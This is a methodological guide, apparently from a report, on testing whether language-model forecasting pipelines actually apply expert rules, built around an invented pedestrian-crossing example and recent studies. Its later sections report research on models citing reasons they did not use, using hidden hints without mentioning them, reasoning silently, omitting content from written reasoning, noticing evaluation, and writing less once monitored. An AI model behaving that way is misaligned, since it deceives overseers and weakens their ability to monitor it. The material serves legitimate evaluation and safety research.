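To test whether mentioning a coat reduces the rule's effect, the tester needs four versions of the prompt, with and without the rule and with and without a coat. Suppose that adding the rule widens the gap between older and younger pedestrians by 0.60 when the records don't mention a coat, but by only 0.30 when they do. Mentioning a coat has then halved the rule's effect. This could happen even if red and grey coats produced identical predictions, so comparing coat colours can't rule it out.

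### Adding sentences and breaking correlations

An irrelevant sentence can disturb a model's reasoning without pushing its predictions in any particular direction. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models short descriptions of two independent causes of one effect. They asked 11 kinds of question, such as how likely one cause was, given the effect and the other cause. Some prompts also contained dummy Latin or sentences from an unrelated story.

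The descriptions didn't say how strong the causes were, so there were no correct answers to score against. Dettki and colleagues instead measured consistency by checking how well a single simple causal model could reproduce all of a language model's answers. Irrelevant text made the answers less consistent, especially when random strings replaced the meaningful variable names. It also weakened a basic inference. If a street is wet and either rain or a burst pipe could be the cause, learning that a pipe burst should make rain less likely. With the extra text, many models lowered their estimates of the probability of rain by less. Asking them to reason step by step largely restored the inference.

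In the invented pipeline, the tester could add "The observer's notebook has a blue cover" to every record and re-estimate the revealed weights of the four rules. If the weight of age shrinks from −0.69 to −0.40, the sentence has weakened the model's use of the age rule, whether or not the average prediction has changed.

Another test breaks a correlation that usually holds. In the invented records, people carry umbrellas when it rains and leave them at home when it doesn't, so a model could rely on the umbrella instead of the weather field. The rain rule raises a prediction of 40% to 50%, and on ordinary records the model below appears to apply it perfectly:

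| | With an umbrella | Without an umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 50% | 43% |
| Dry | 47% | 40% |

The two unusual records, 43% and 47%, show that rain adds only 0.12 to the log-odds, about 30% of what the rule specifies, and the umbrella adds the rest. This model would underestimate how often people cross in a town where they wear raincoats instead of carrying umbrellas.

### When changing one fact changes others

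A weakness of the umbrella test is that a person carrying an umbrella may have just walked through a shower, so the model might infer a wet road even though the record describes a dry day. More generally, changing one stated fact can change what the model infers about facts the prompt leaves out.

Gui and Toubia (2025) showed this in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* by asking GPT-4o mini to act as a customer and varying the prices of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the normal price. Raising a product's price also raised the model's estimates of what the customer had paid last time and what the competing product cost, and made its estimate of the expiry date later. Adjusting those estimates is sensible for someone who comes across a high price in a shop, but wrong for an experiment that changes only one price.

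The resulting predictions were implausible. Among about 1,000 people who answered a similar survey, demand fell as prices rose. The model's simulated demand rose at first and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero. They trace the problem to an ambiguous prompt, which could mean either that someone set the price at $5 or that the price happened to be $5.

For the age rule, too, it matters which question the pipeline is meant to answer. The expert's 25% describes older pedestrians as they are, including any tendency to walk slowly. If the model assumes slower walking when the age changes from 30 to 71, that assumption is part of the rule, and giving both pedestrians the same walking speed would remove some of the effect the expert described. But the council may want to know how many more people would step out if it lowered the speed limit. If the model assumes a narrow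 residential street whenever the car is slow, its estimate will mix the effect of speed with the effect of the street.

Specifying the other facts only partly solves the problem. Adding demographic details to the simulated customers improved Gui and Toubia's results, but the demand curve still didn't match people's. When they fixed the competing product's price in their Coca-Cola example, the simulated customers bought the drink only if it cost no more than its competitor, whereas real shoppers often don't compare prices that carefully. In a separate test, they increased the number of personal details from 14 to 30 in stages. The error fell at first and then rose, perhaps because the model gave too much weight to whatever the prompt mentioned.

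Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, offer a way to detect the hidden changes. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. The model may start playing a serious athlete if the coach is technical, and someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms. They check for this by asking the simulated person about traits the conversation could not have changed, such as race. If the answers differ between the two coaches, the model is no longer simulating the same kind of person. They found evidence of this drift in several major families of models.

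The tester could do the same in the invented pipeline by asking how many lanes the road has. Suppose the model says two lanes in 90 of 100 runs when the car is travelling at 30 km/h, but in only 50 of 100 when it is travelling at 60 km/h. The record should then state the number of lanes. To allow for noise, the tester should compare this 40-point gap with the gap between two batches of runs on the same record. The question also has to concern something that affects crossing, so stable answers about the colour of the lamp posts would not be reassuring.

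Lin and colleagues found that specifying more traits substantially reduced the drift when those traits were relevant to both the change and the outcome. Less relevant traits helped inconsistently and sometimes made the drift worse. A tester should therefore add only the few facts that the check shows are shifting.

Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment. Their revised prompt explains that each customer sees one price, drawn at random from a stated range. This explanation reduced the error in every model they tested, by 1% to over 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between simulated and real purchase rates fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still very large. After fine-tuning on survey data, the gap was 13 points without the explanation and 11 with it.

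The revised prompt also asks the model to act as an expert in predicting customer behavior rather than as a customer, and it reveals the range of prices. Either change might account for some of the gain. The prompts a prediction pipeline uses for ordinary records would not include the explanation, so it suits a question about a new speed limit better than a test of how the pipeline normally behaves.

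### Realistic predictions with the wrong effects

Developers often check a simulation by comparing its answers with real ones, but a close match is weak evidence that the simulation correctly predicts the effect of a change. Suppose 40% of pedestrians step out before the council installs a warning light, and 30% do afterwards. A model that predicts 50% and 40% is ten points too high both times but correctly predicts the ten-point drop. A model that predicts 35% both times is only five points off each time but predicts no drop.

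As *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses, a model's error about a person cancels out when the tester subtracts the model's prediction for one condition from its prediction for the other, provided the model doesn't systematically favour one condition.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how often the two kinds of accuracy occur together. They used an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries, each of whom received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku predicted each person's beliefs, support for climate policies and effort on a task that paid for tree planting. The table shows the errors of these models and of two regressions trained on the human data, on a 100-point scale.

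| | Average error for a person's answers | Average error for the effect of a message |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models were almost as good as the regressions at predicting answers and about half as good at predicting effects. Across countries, the correlation between errors in predicting answers and errors in predicting effects was only 0.10.

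Choosing the prompt with the most realistic answers increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. That prompt included real responses from six similar people. For Claude's predictions of effort on the task, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt with reasoning from a theory of environmental values reduced the error in eight of nine combinations, but a developer who looked only at realism would not have consistently picked it.

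One cause seems to be that the models inferred behaviour from attitudes. Among the participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and effort on the task was 0.11, but in GPT-4o mini's simulated answers it was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt. When Li and Ji reversed the persuasive content of some messages, GPT-4o mini's predicted beliefs generally moved in the right direction, but its predicted effort did not move consistently in either direction. The pattern recurred in two further experiments, but these were also about climate change and the models were small, so the size of the gap may differ for larger models or other subjects.

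A crossing pipeline may therefore be unable to predict the effect of a warning light even if it matches the records by predicting 40% for all pedestrians and 25% for older ones. Testing that ability requires comparing its predictions with results from places that installed a light.

### Demographic labels and demographic rules

A prompt can include a demographic label, such as "Age: 71", or a demographic rule, such as "Being 65 or over halves the odds of crossing". The rule gives the model an expert's estimate to apply. With only the label, the model has to use whatever it learned about older people in training. Two large studies from 2026 test labels, and readers could easily mistake their results for evidence about rules.

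Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, asked five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters how a person with certain characteristics would rate a text for toxicity, sentiment, politeness, offensiveness or emotion. They tried every combination of the characteristics available for each task and measured how well the models' answers agreed with the real raters' answers. For all tasks except emotion, they used a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

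On toxicity, Mistral's agreement rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's LGBTQ status and political affiliation. No model did best when given all eight characteristics. On politeness, four of the five models did best when given none, and adding race cut Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252 and DeepSeek's from 0.244 to 0.101.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that agreement consistently peaks with one to three characteristics. In about half of the 25 combinations of model and task, the best prompt contained no demographic information. Their method also favours partial lists. Eight characteristics make 56 different sets of three but only one set of eight, so the best set of three is more likely to score well by luck. Luck doesn't explain the large drops on politeness, however, which are the more useful warning for a developer who plans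 to include every field in the database.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) examined which groups the labels help. They had 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters rate the politeness, intimacy and offensiveness of 7,210 texts. For each text, they compared the probabilities a model gave to five possible ratings with the ratings from a group, such as Black annotators. They scored the similarity from 0 to 1, where a change of 0.033 is equivalent to moving about 13% of the probability one step on the five-point scale.

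Without a demographic label, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Labels improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models, which had no post-training. Among the 12 post-trained assistant models, labels improved the match for five, worsened it for five and left two unchanged. In the assistant models, a label moved the ratings closer to those of White annotators and men, and further from those of Black and Asian annotators and women. The largest average loss was for Black annotators. Asking an assistant model to answer as a Black annotator reduced its match with Black annotators by an average of 0.033, and by 0.074 on offensiveness, compared with using no label.

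Occhipinti and colleagues summarise this as a gain for majority groups and a loss for minorities. Education doesn't fit that description, since the match improved for people with a high-school education and worsened for those with graduate degrees.

Their most useful comparison for a tester sets the shift a label caused against the real difference between the group and the average annotator. These are results for the assistant models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

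| Task and label | Real difference | Shift caused by the label |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness, White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Politeness, Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models exaggerated one real difference between groups, produced one that does not exist, and reversed a third. They also rated the emails as less polite than people did, and nearly any demographic label raised their ratings. Labels therefore often improved the match with human politeness ratings for a reason unrelated to the group.

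Neither study told the models how a group's ratings differ from the average, so neither shows whether a model would follow such a rule. The rule might correct the model's stereotype or add to it. If a prompt stated that Black annotators' offensiveness ratings average 0.052 above the mean, a model that already shifts by 0.080 from the label alone could end up at 0.132. The tester should therefore run three versions of the invented pipeline: one with no age in the record, one with the age only, and one with both the age and the rule. The version with the rule should come closest to the expert's gap, whatever effect the age has on its own.

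### Models that withhold group differences

Some models may ignore a demographic rule because their training discourages them from distinguishing between groups. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) proposes two measures that can detect this. Difference awareness is how often a model correctly treats groups differently when it should. Contextual awareness is how often the model is correct when it treats groups differently.

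The measures can be adapted to the age rule. Suppose the tester has 100 pairs of records with ages 30 and 70, for which the predictions should differ, and 100 pairs with ages 30 and 50, for which they should not. If a model lowers the prediction for the older person in 80 of the first set and 40 of the second, its difference awareness is 80%. Its contextual awareness is 67%, because 80 of the 120 pairs it treated differently were in the first set. This model responds to age but applies the rule too widely.

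A model could also score low on difference awareness because it doesn't know the facts. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), which tests ten models, therefore leaves out the benchmark's factual questions and keeps those about when different treatment is justified. Putting an expert rule in the prompt removes much of this ambiguity because the rule supplies the fact.

The form of the question may matter too. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, the psychologists Nykko Vitali and Mahzarin Banaji told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. When asked for numbers, GPT-4o typically gave the man a 73% chance of being the doctor, and Claude gave him 67%. In another test, the man and the woman had both performed surgery, and the models had to choose whether the man was less, equally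 or more likely to be a doctor. Both models chose "equally likely" in all 210 runs. They also gave low ratings to an imaginary person who said the man was more likely, and Claude nearly always gave the lowest possible rating for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence.

Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models condemned someone for using base rates that they had used themselves. But the answer "equally likely" is defensible. In almost every run of the first test, the models answered that no nurses perform surgery. If that is true, anyone who has performed surgery is not a nurse, and the base rate no longer matters. Even if 1% of nurses and 50% of doctors performed surgery, the probability of being a doctor would rise from 73% to 99% for the man and from 27% to 95% for the woman.

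The condemnation is harder to defend in their other examples. Many people who are not firefighters have put out a fire, so the base rate should still count, yet the models' responses condemned the same kind of statement. A tester can separate a model's forecasts from its judgments about stating them by asking for each pedestrian's probability of crossing in a separate request, then asking directly which pedestrian is more likely to cross. If only the direct question produces "equally likely", the pipeline should store the separate probabilities.

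Some models decline to answer, which can bias a test's results. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, asked models to infer the race of 17,998 North Carolina voters from their names. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled, the highest figure of any tool, but it labelled only 50.5%. It explicitly refused in 21% of cases, and most of its other non-answers were "Unknown". An older tool, pyethnicity, did slightly better on the voters that both labelled, at 90.0%.

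Haiku's "Unknown" answers fell disproportionately on older Black voters, which caused most of the error in its estimate of the age gap between White and Black voters. White voters were on average 4.3 years older, but Haiku's labels gave a gap of 10.3 years. The wording of the request also had a large effect. In a trial with 200 names, explaining that the results were for aggregate research raised the share that Haiku labelled from 50% to 82%, but its accuracy on the labelled names fell from 80% to 61%. Asking about "ethnic or cultural background" cut the share labelled to 1%.

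Guessing someone's race from a name is a different task from applying a known group's rate to a forecast, and some of the "Unknown" answers may reflect real uncertainty. But the same bias could arise in the invented pipeline. Suppose the age rule works and the correct prediction is 20% for half of the older pedestrians and 30% for the other half. If the model refuses to answer for the first half, the average prediction rises from 25% to 30%, and the age effect appears to be −0.44 instead of −0.69. The tester should report refusals separately for each age group, compare the two prompts only on records the model answered under both, and check which records this excludes.

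### Whether to use group rates at all

The case for using group rates is that they make forecasts more accurate, as the earlier comparison of 25% and 40% forecasts for older pedestrians showed. Treating everyone alike can also ignore real needs, and *Fairness through Difference Awareness* starts from the view that models should sometimes distinguish between groups.

The objection is that a group rate judges people by what others like them have done. Splitting the errors in that comparison by what the pedestrians did shows who bears the cost:

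| Older pedestrians | Squared error when predicting 40% | Squared error when predicting 25% |
|---|---|---|
| The 75 in 100 who wait | 0.16 | 0.0625 |
| The 25 in 100 who cross | 0.36 | 0.5625 |

The rule improves the forecast on average by making it better for people who wait and worse for people who cross. A car that uses the forecast to decide when to brake would then have a worse forecast for the people in the road. The objection is stronger when a person's group is guessed. Pipal and colleagues point out that every name-based tool assigns categories to people who did not choose them.

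Better information about the individual can reduce the conflict. If older people cross less often mainly because they walk slowly, the pipeline can record walking speed and use a rule about speed instead of age. The expert should then check whether age still matters among people who walk at the same speed. If it doesn't, keeping the age rule would count slow walking twice, and the forecast for an older person who walks briskly would be too low.

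A developer can also keep the group rate in the forecast and choose a more cautious action. VLM-VPI, the simulated driving system described earlier, uses code to lengthen its braking distances for seniors. This may not be enough in lending or hiring, where the law can forbid using a characteristic even if it predicts the outcome. A model that ignores a rule about sex in a credit prompt would fail a test of faithful application, even though the problem is the rule.

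## Whether the model's explanation shows that a rule was used

If the invented crossing pipeline requires a reason with each forecast, the model might write, "She is 71, and being 65 or over halves the odds of crossing, so I put it at 25%." The model could have copied the age rule from the prompt whether or not the rule affected the number, but a developer who reads this explanation will probably assume that it did.

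A model uses a rule if changing the rule changes the prediction, and mentions a rule if its explanation refers to it. The tests described so far measure use. An explanation directly shows only that the model mentioned a rule, so a tester has to find out how strongly mentioning a rule is correlated with using it.

### Pairing explanations with rule effects

The table gives an invented example of each combination for the 71-year-old.

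| | The rule changes the prediction | The rule does not change the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | "Her age halves the odds." 25% with the rule, 40% without it | "Her age halves the odds." 40% with or without the rule |
| Not mentioned | "The car is close." 25% with the rule, 40% without it | "The car is close." 40% with or without the rule |

The most dangerous case is when the model mentions a rule but doesn't use it, because the explanation gives the developer a reason to stop checking. The poker agent described earlier sometimes restated a rule and then acted against it. When the model neither mentions nor uses the rule, it has failed for a 71-year-old, to whom the rule applies, but behaved correctly for a 30-year-old.

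To fill in the table for a real pipeline, the tester needs each record's explanation and rule effect. Suppose the model has no age effect of its own, so deleting the rule should raise the log-odds for an older pedestrian by 0.69. The tester could count the rule as used if the rise exceeds half of that. With the rerun noise assumed earlier, a single pair of predictions would put about 27% of records in the wrong column. Averaging ten runs of each prompt cuts this to about 3%. If ten runs cost too much, the tester can instead compare the average rule effect in records where the rule appears in the explanation with the average in records where it doesn't.

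The tester also has to decide what counts as mentioning the rule. "She is 71" refers only to the age field, and "older people are careful" could come from the model's training, but "halves the odds" almost certainly comes from the rule. Because explanations vary between runs, the tester might count a record as mentioning the rule if the explanations from at least half of its runs refer to it.

Suppose 200 records of older pedestrians give these results:

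| | Rule used | Rule not used |
|---|---|---|
| Rule mentioned | 90 | 70 |
| Rule not mentioned | 20 | 20 |

The model mentions the rule in 82% of the records where it used it and in 78% of those where it didn't. The likelihood ratio is only 1.05, so a mention raises the probability that the model used the rule from 55% to 56%. A model that recited every rule in every explanation would have a ratio of 1.

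The order of the reason and the forecast also matters. A reason written after the forecast cannot have influenced it. If the model writes the reason first, that reason becomes part of the text it continues from, so asking for it may lead the model to apply a rule it would otherwise have ignored. The tester should use the same order as the pipeline.

### Naming the attribute that drove a choice

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (June 2026), Gabriel Freedman and Francesca Toni compared what models named as most important in their decisions with what their choices implied. Each problem offered two options rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and each option was better than the other on at least one. In one theme, the options were drugs rated for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to choose the one that would do most for patients over five years.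 The other themes were public policies and software. The model answered in a single line with its choice and the most important attribute, such as "A. Safety".

Freedman and Toni tested four model families, each with and without reasoning. They showed every problem in two attribute orders, swapped the labels A and B, and repeated each version of the problem three times. They then used regression on the answers to 400 problems to estimate the weight of each attribute, separately for each model setting and theme.

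An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the options on that attribute. For example, suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.8. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.2 and safety 1.6. Safety is then the inferred driver of a choice for A, although efficacy has the larger weight.

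On 100 new problems, the regressions predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. Weighting every attribute equally would have predicted 69.2%, so the models had fairly stable priorities of their own. But the attribute a model named matched the one inferred to have driven its choice only 61.0% of the time. The table averages the results over the three themes.

| Model | Choices predicted, without reasoning | With reasoning | Named attribute matched, without reasoning | With reasoning |
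|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87% | 86% | 70% | 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 83% | 80% | 48% | 64% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83% | 82% | 60% | 69% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77% | 65% | 56% | 44% |

Reasoning made the named attribute more accurate in three model families and less accurate in Ministral. Ministral's reasoning version is a separately trained model, and its choices were also less predictable.

The 61% partly reflects how Freedman and Toni defined a match. They took the driver from the option that the regression predicted, so if the regression predicted A but the model chose B because B was safer, "safety" counted as a mismatch. A model that always named an advantage of its chosen option could therefore score no more than about 80%. When the regression predicted the choice correctly, the named attribute matched the driver in up to 76% of cases.

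However, the task was easy. If the ratings were spread evenly, each option had exactly one advantage in about a quarter of the problems, so there was only one sensible answer. Picking one of the chosen option's advantages at random would match the driver about two-thirds of the time.

Many of the mismatches also occurred when the two largest contributions to the model's choice were nearly equal. In such cases, the model named an attribute other than the largest contributor 42% of the time, compared with 11% when one attribute clearly led. Asking a forecaster for its single most important reason will cause the same problem whenever two rules have similar effects, so a tester should ask how much each factor mattered.

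To check the regression's findings, Freedman and Toni altered the options in 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the driver the regression inferred. The cases came from three combinations of model and theme, all run without reasoning.

| Change to the options | Choice changed when applied to the inferred driver | Choice changed when applied to the named attribute |
|---|---|---|
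| Attribute removed | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Attribute set to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

The inferred driver clearly had more influence than the named attribute. The named attribute may have had little influence at all in these cases, because models often changed their choices anyway. Across the study, two answers to the same problem disagreed about 27% of the time when only the attribute order, the labels or the random sampling differed.

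Freedman and Toni also asked each model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each difference was, without showing it the choice it had made. The highest-scoring attribute matched the driver 61.3% of the time, as often as the attribute the model had named when it chose. The explanations may therefore reflect a general idea of what matters in choosing a drug and contain little information about how the model made that particular choice.

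When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the label's border, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases. But the regression seldom found it to be the driver either, so the result doesn't show whether a model influenced by a red coat would name the coat.

### Models that learned random weights

More encouraging evidence comes from models trained on preferences that could not be guessed. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, including size and ceiling height. The researchers drew each character's attribute weights at random between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training data contained 50 choices per character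 and never stated the weights.

The models learned the weights well. The weights estimated by regression from their later choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, in separate conversations where the models stated no choice from which they could infer their weights. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the weights estimated from their choices, where 1 is a perfect match.

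| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The researchers trained the models further on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The original models could rely only on common sense and had almost no success, so the trained models must have learned something about their own weights.

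The improvement also extended to 100 new characters, for whom the models had no trained preferences. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This improvement is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense about which cereal Jean Valjean would like, for example, could shape both the choices and the reports. The extra training may also have taught the models how to use the scale, including its negative half.

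Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Training a model to choose low ceilings might also train it to say it prefers them, without linking that statement to the process that makes the choice. This distinction would matter in a pipeline if changing the prompt altered the model's choices but not its stated preferences.

### Why both results can hold

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that models report their priorities partly but not fully, and much of the apparent difference comes from the measures used. If the true and reported weights both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.54 means that the reports put two randomly chosen attributes in the right order about 68% of the time, and a correlation of 0.74 means they do so about 77% of the time. These rates are close to the 61% rate at which models named the right driver, although a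 correlation of 0.74 sounds much better.

The two studies also asked different questions. Plunkett and colleagues asked for the general weights behind a kind of decision, while Freedman and Toni asked what had mattered most in one particular choice. A model could correctly report that age has the largest weight in the invented pipeline and still misidentify the reason for one forecast, for example by citing age when the forecast was for a 30-year-old in the rain.

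Neither study put the weights in the prompt, which makes a test of explanations harder to interpret. The new model in the invented pipeline, described in the section on weights, had these results. Suppose that, when asked for its weights, it simply repeats the prompt:

| Factor | Stated weight | Revealed weight | Weight the model reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | −0.69 | −0.35 | −0.69 |
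| Rain | +0.41 | +0.40 | +0.41 |
| Unlit night | −0.51 | −0.10 | −0.51 |
| Walking in a group | +0.34 | +0.34 | +0.34 |

The reported weights correlate at 0.99 with the revealed ones, even though they overstate the effect of darkness fivefold and the model has no information about its own behaviour. A tester should therefore look at the factors where the stated and revealed weights differ. A reported weight of −0.10 for an unlit night would give real information about the model.

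As a baseline, the tester can give a second model the same prompt, record and forecast, and ask it to guess why the first model gave that number. If its guesses match the measured rule effects as well as the first model's own explanations do, those explanations contain only what an outsider could have inferred.

### Hidden hints

The two studies asked models directly for their priorities. Older research examines what models mention in their reasoning when they aren't asked about their priorities. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues planted a bias in the prompt, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on a new question, but justified it with plausible reasoning that left out the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025)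 also tested models trained to reason before answering, using prompts that contained hints about the answer. The models often used a hint without mentioning it.

The tester asks a question without the hint and again with it, then reads the reasoning when the answer changed to the hinted one. Some answers would have changed anyway, so the tester should also count changes to answers that the hint did not support. In the invented pipeline, the hint could be a note that an earlier forecaster put the chance of crossing at 80%. If the forecast rises from 40% to 55% and the explanation refers only to age and the car's distance, the model probably used the note without mentioning it.

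Plunkett and colleagues point out that such studies test whether models state their reasons without being asked, not whether they can do so when asked. A model that leaves out a hint might describe the hint's effect accurately if asked directly. Any explanation also has to leave something out, so a short one that omits a minor influence is not necessarily misleading.

Tests with hidden hints leave a larger gap for expert rules. They reveal influences that a model uses without mentioning, such as the red coat, but a developer relying on an age rule is more worried that the model will cite the rule without using it. How often models omit hints is weak evidence of how often they claim to have followed a rule they ignored. To test that, the tester can ask for explanations in the earlier test with multipliers of 0.35 and 0.65. If the explanation quotes the right multiplier each time but the forecast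 stays at 25%, the model is mentioning the number without using it.

### Reasoning that does not appear in the text

Reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, can still reveal a lot. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this as potentially far more effective at catching misbehaviour than checking actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) also recommends it, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

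By December 2026, there was evidence that models' explanations were becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested frontier models before release and reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system misbehaving were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

One of their measures is the hardest maths problem a model can solve without writing out any working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the earlier models was about six minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty.

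The arithmetic for all four rules in the invented pipeline would take a student a minute or two. A model with this ability could apply every rule without writing any of them down. It could also write out a tidy calculation but get its forecast in some other way. The maths result shows only that a model can work silently, not that it does so when it has room to write. Visible steps are probably more informative for weaker models. For instance, the open-weight models that Filbry and colleagues tested were far from the correct probabilities until they could reason in writing.

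The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. A crossing forecast needs only a few lines of reasoning, so length would not make omissions difficult. 凤凰网科技 notes that the report has no figures on how often models omit content without being told to.

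These abilities are likely to keep growing. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models that are better at predicting text in the first stage of training also reason better without writing their reasoning out. Some design changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control over what its written reasoning contains. Earlier OpenAI work had found that models were surprisingly bad at this kind of control and got worse with more post-training, but the later finding suggests that developers should not count on that pattern continuing.

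A tester can check whether a forecast depends on the written steps by editing them. Suppose the model writes that the odds for an older pedestrian are 0.667 × 0.5 = 0.333. The tester changes the result to 0.5 and lets the model continue. A forecast of 33% would show that the model relied on the written figure. A forecast of 25% could mean either that the model ignored the text or that it noticed the mistake and corrected it. Not every commercial service allows such edits.

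Models may also write differently if they suspect they are being tested. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored. Telling a model that its explanation will be checked could therefore produce explanations unlike those in normal use.

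### What explanations can do in a pipeline

Explanations are most useful for finding out how a model misread a rule. If the forecast for the 71-year-old is 20%, the tester can't tell why from the number alone. If the model writes "older people are half as likely to cross, so 40% becomes 20%", it has probably confused odds with probability. If it writes that she is leaning forward and so has already started to cross, it may be applying the exception for people in the road too early. The tester can check for the first mistake by changing the base rate to 60%, since halving the probability would then give 30%, while halving the odds would give 42.9%. For the second, the tester can run the same record with her standing upright.

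A model's explanations can also suggest factors to test. A tester might read the explanations for the 50 records with the largest errors and list every factor that the rules don't cover. If twelve explanations mention an umbrella, it is worth running a swap test on it. Coat colour still needs testing even if no explanation mentions it, because a model can use a cue without mentioning it.

Software can check some explanations. For example, if the model writes that the odds are 0.5, its stored forecast should be 33.3%, so a forecast of 45% doesn't match the explanation. This check catches copying and arithmetic mistakes, but an explanation that passes could still have been written to fit a number the model had already reached.

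Good explanations cannot replace the pass marks set before the test, however many there are. If a thousand forecasts all cited the age rule, we would know that the model can find the rule in its prompt, but not that the forecasts fell by about 0.69 in log-odds or that nothing else affected them.

Explanations can sometimes serve as a quick check between full tests, provided the tester has measured how informative they are. In the invented results above, a mention of the rule had a likelihood ratio of 1.05, which made it useless as evidence. With another model, the ratio might be 5, and a mention would raise the probability that the model had used the rule from 55% to 86%. A sudden drop in mentions would then be a good reason to run the deletion and reversal tests again. The ratio applies only to one model and one prompt, so the tester has to measure it again after changing either.

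## What to do when a rule is not applied

A developer can fix most test failures more cheaply than by switching to a larger model. The table lists repairs for the invented crossing pipeline, roughly in order of cost.

| What the tests found | Repair |
|---|---|
| A red coat raises the forecast | Delete coat colour from the records |
| The age rule has no effect, or the model uses only its direction | Rewrite the rule with its size, scope and precedence |
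| The model picks the right multipliers but gets the wrong total | Have code do the arithmetic |
| An unlit night gets a fifth of its stated weight | Have the model report the facts and a formula apply the weights |
| The model ignores the prior or clings to it | Have a statistical model combine the prior with the data |
| The model follows a rule about category K but not plausible multipliers for age | Fine-tune the model, or take it out of this step |

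Deleting a field is safe only if the field has no bearing on the outcome. The coat colour is safe to delete, but an umbrella might be the only sign in the record that the road is still wet.

### Rewriting the rule

"Older pedestrians are more cautious" doesn't specify who counts as older, how much to change the forecast, when to make an exception, or how to combine the rule with others. A fuller version for the invented pipeline would be: "If the age field is 65 or more, multiply the odds of crossing by 0.5. If the age is missing or the pedestrian is already in the road, make no adjustment for age. If several rules apply, multiply by all of them." If the tests show that the model follows this rule regardless of other evidence, the developer can add that other details of the case may still raise or lower the forecast.

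If a developer tries ten wordings on the same 223 records and keeps the best one, its score is partly due to luck. The developer should choose the wording on one set of records and check it against the pass marks on another.

When the rules are scattered through a long document, a checklist can help. *Compile, Don't Memorize* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model converts a document once into a checklist with fixed headings, such as what the answer must do, what it must not do and which rules are conditional. The model also writes small programs to check whatever code can check. It then answers each question with the checklist in its prompt, and revises the draft if the programs find at least two violations.

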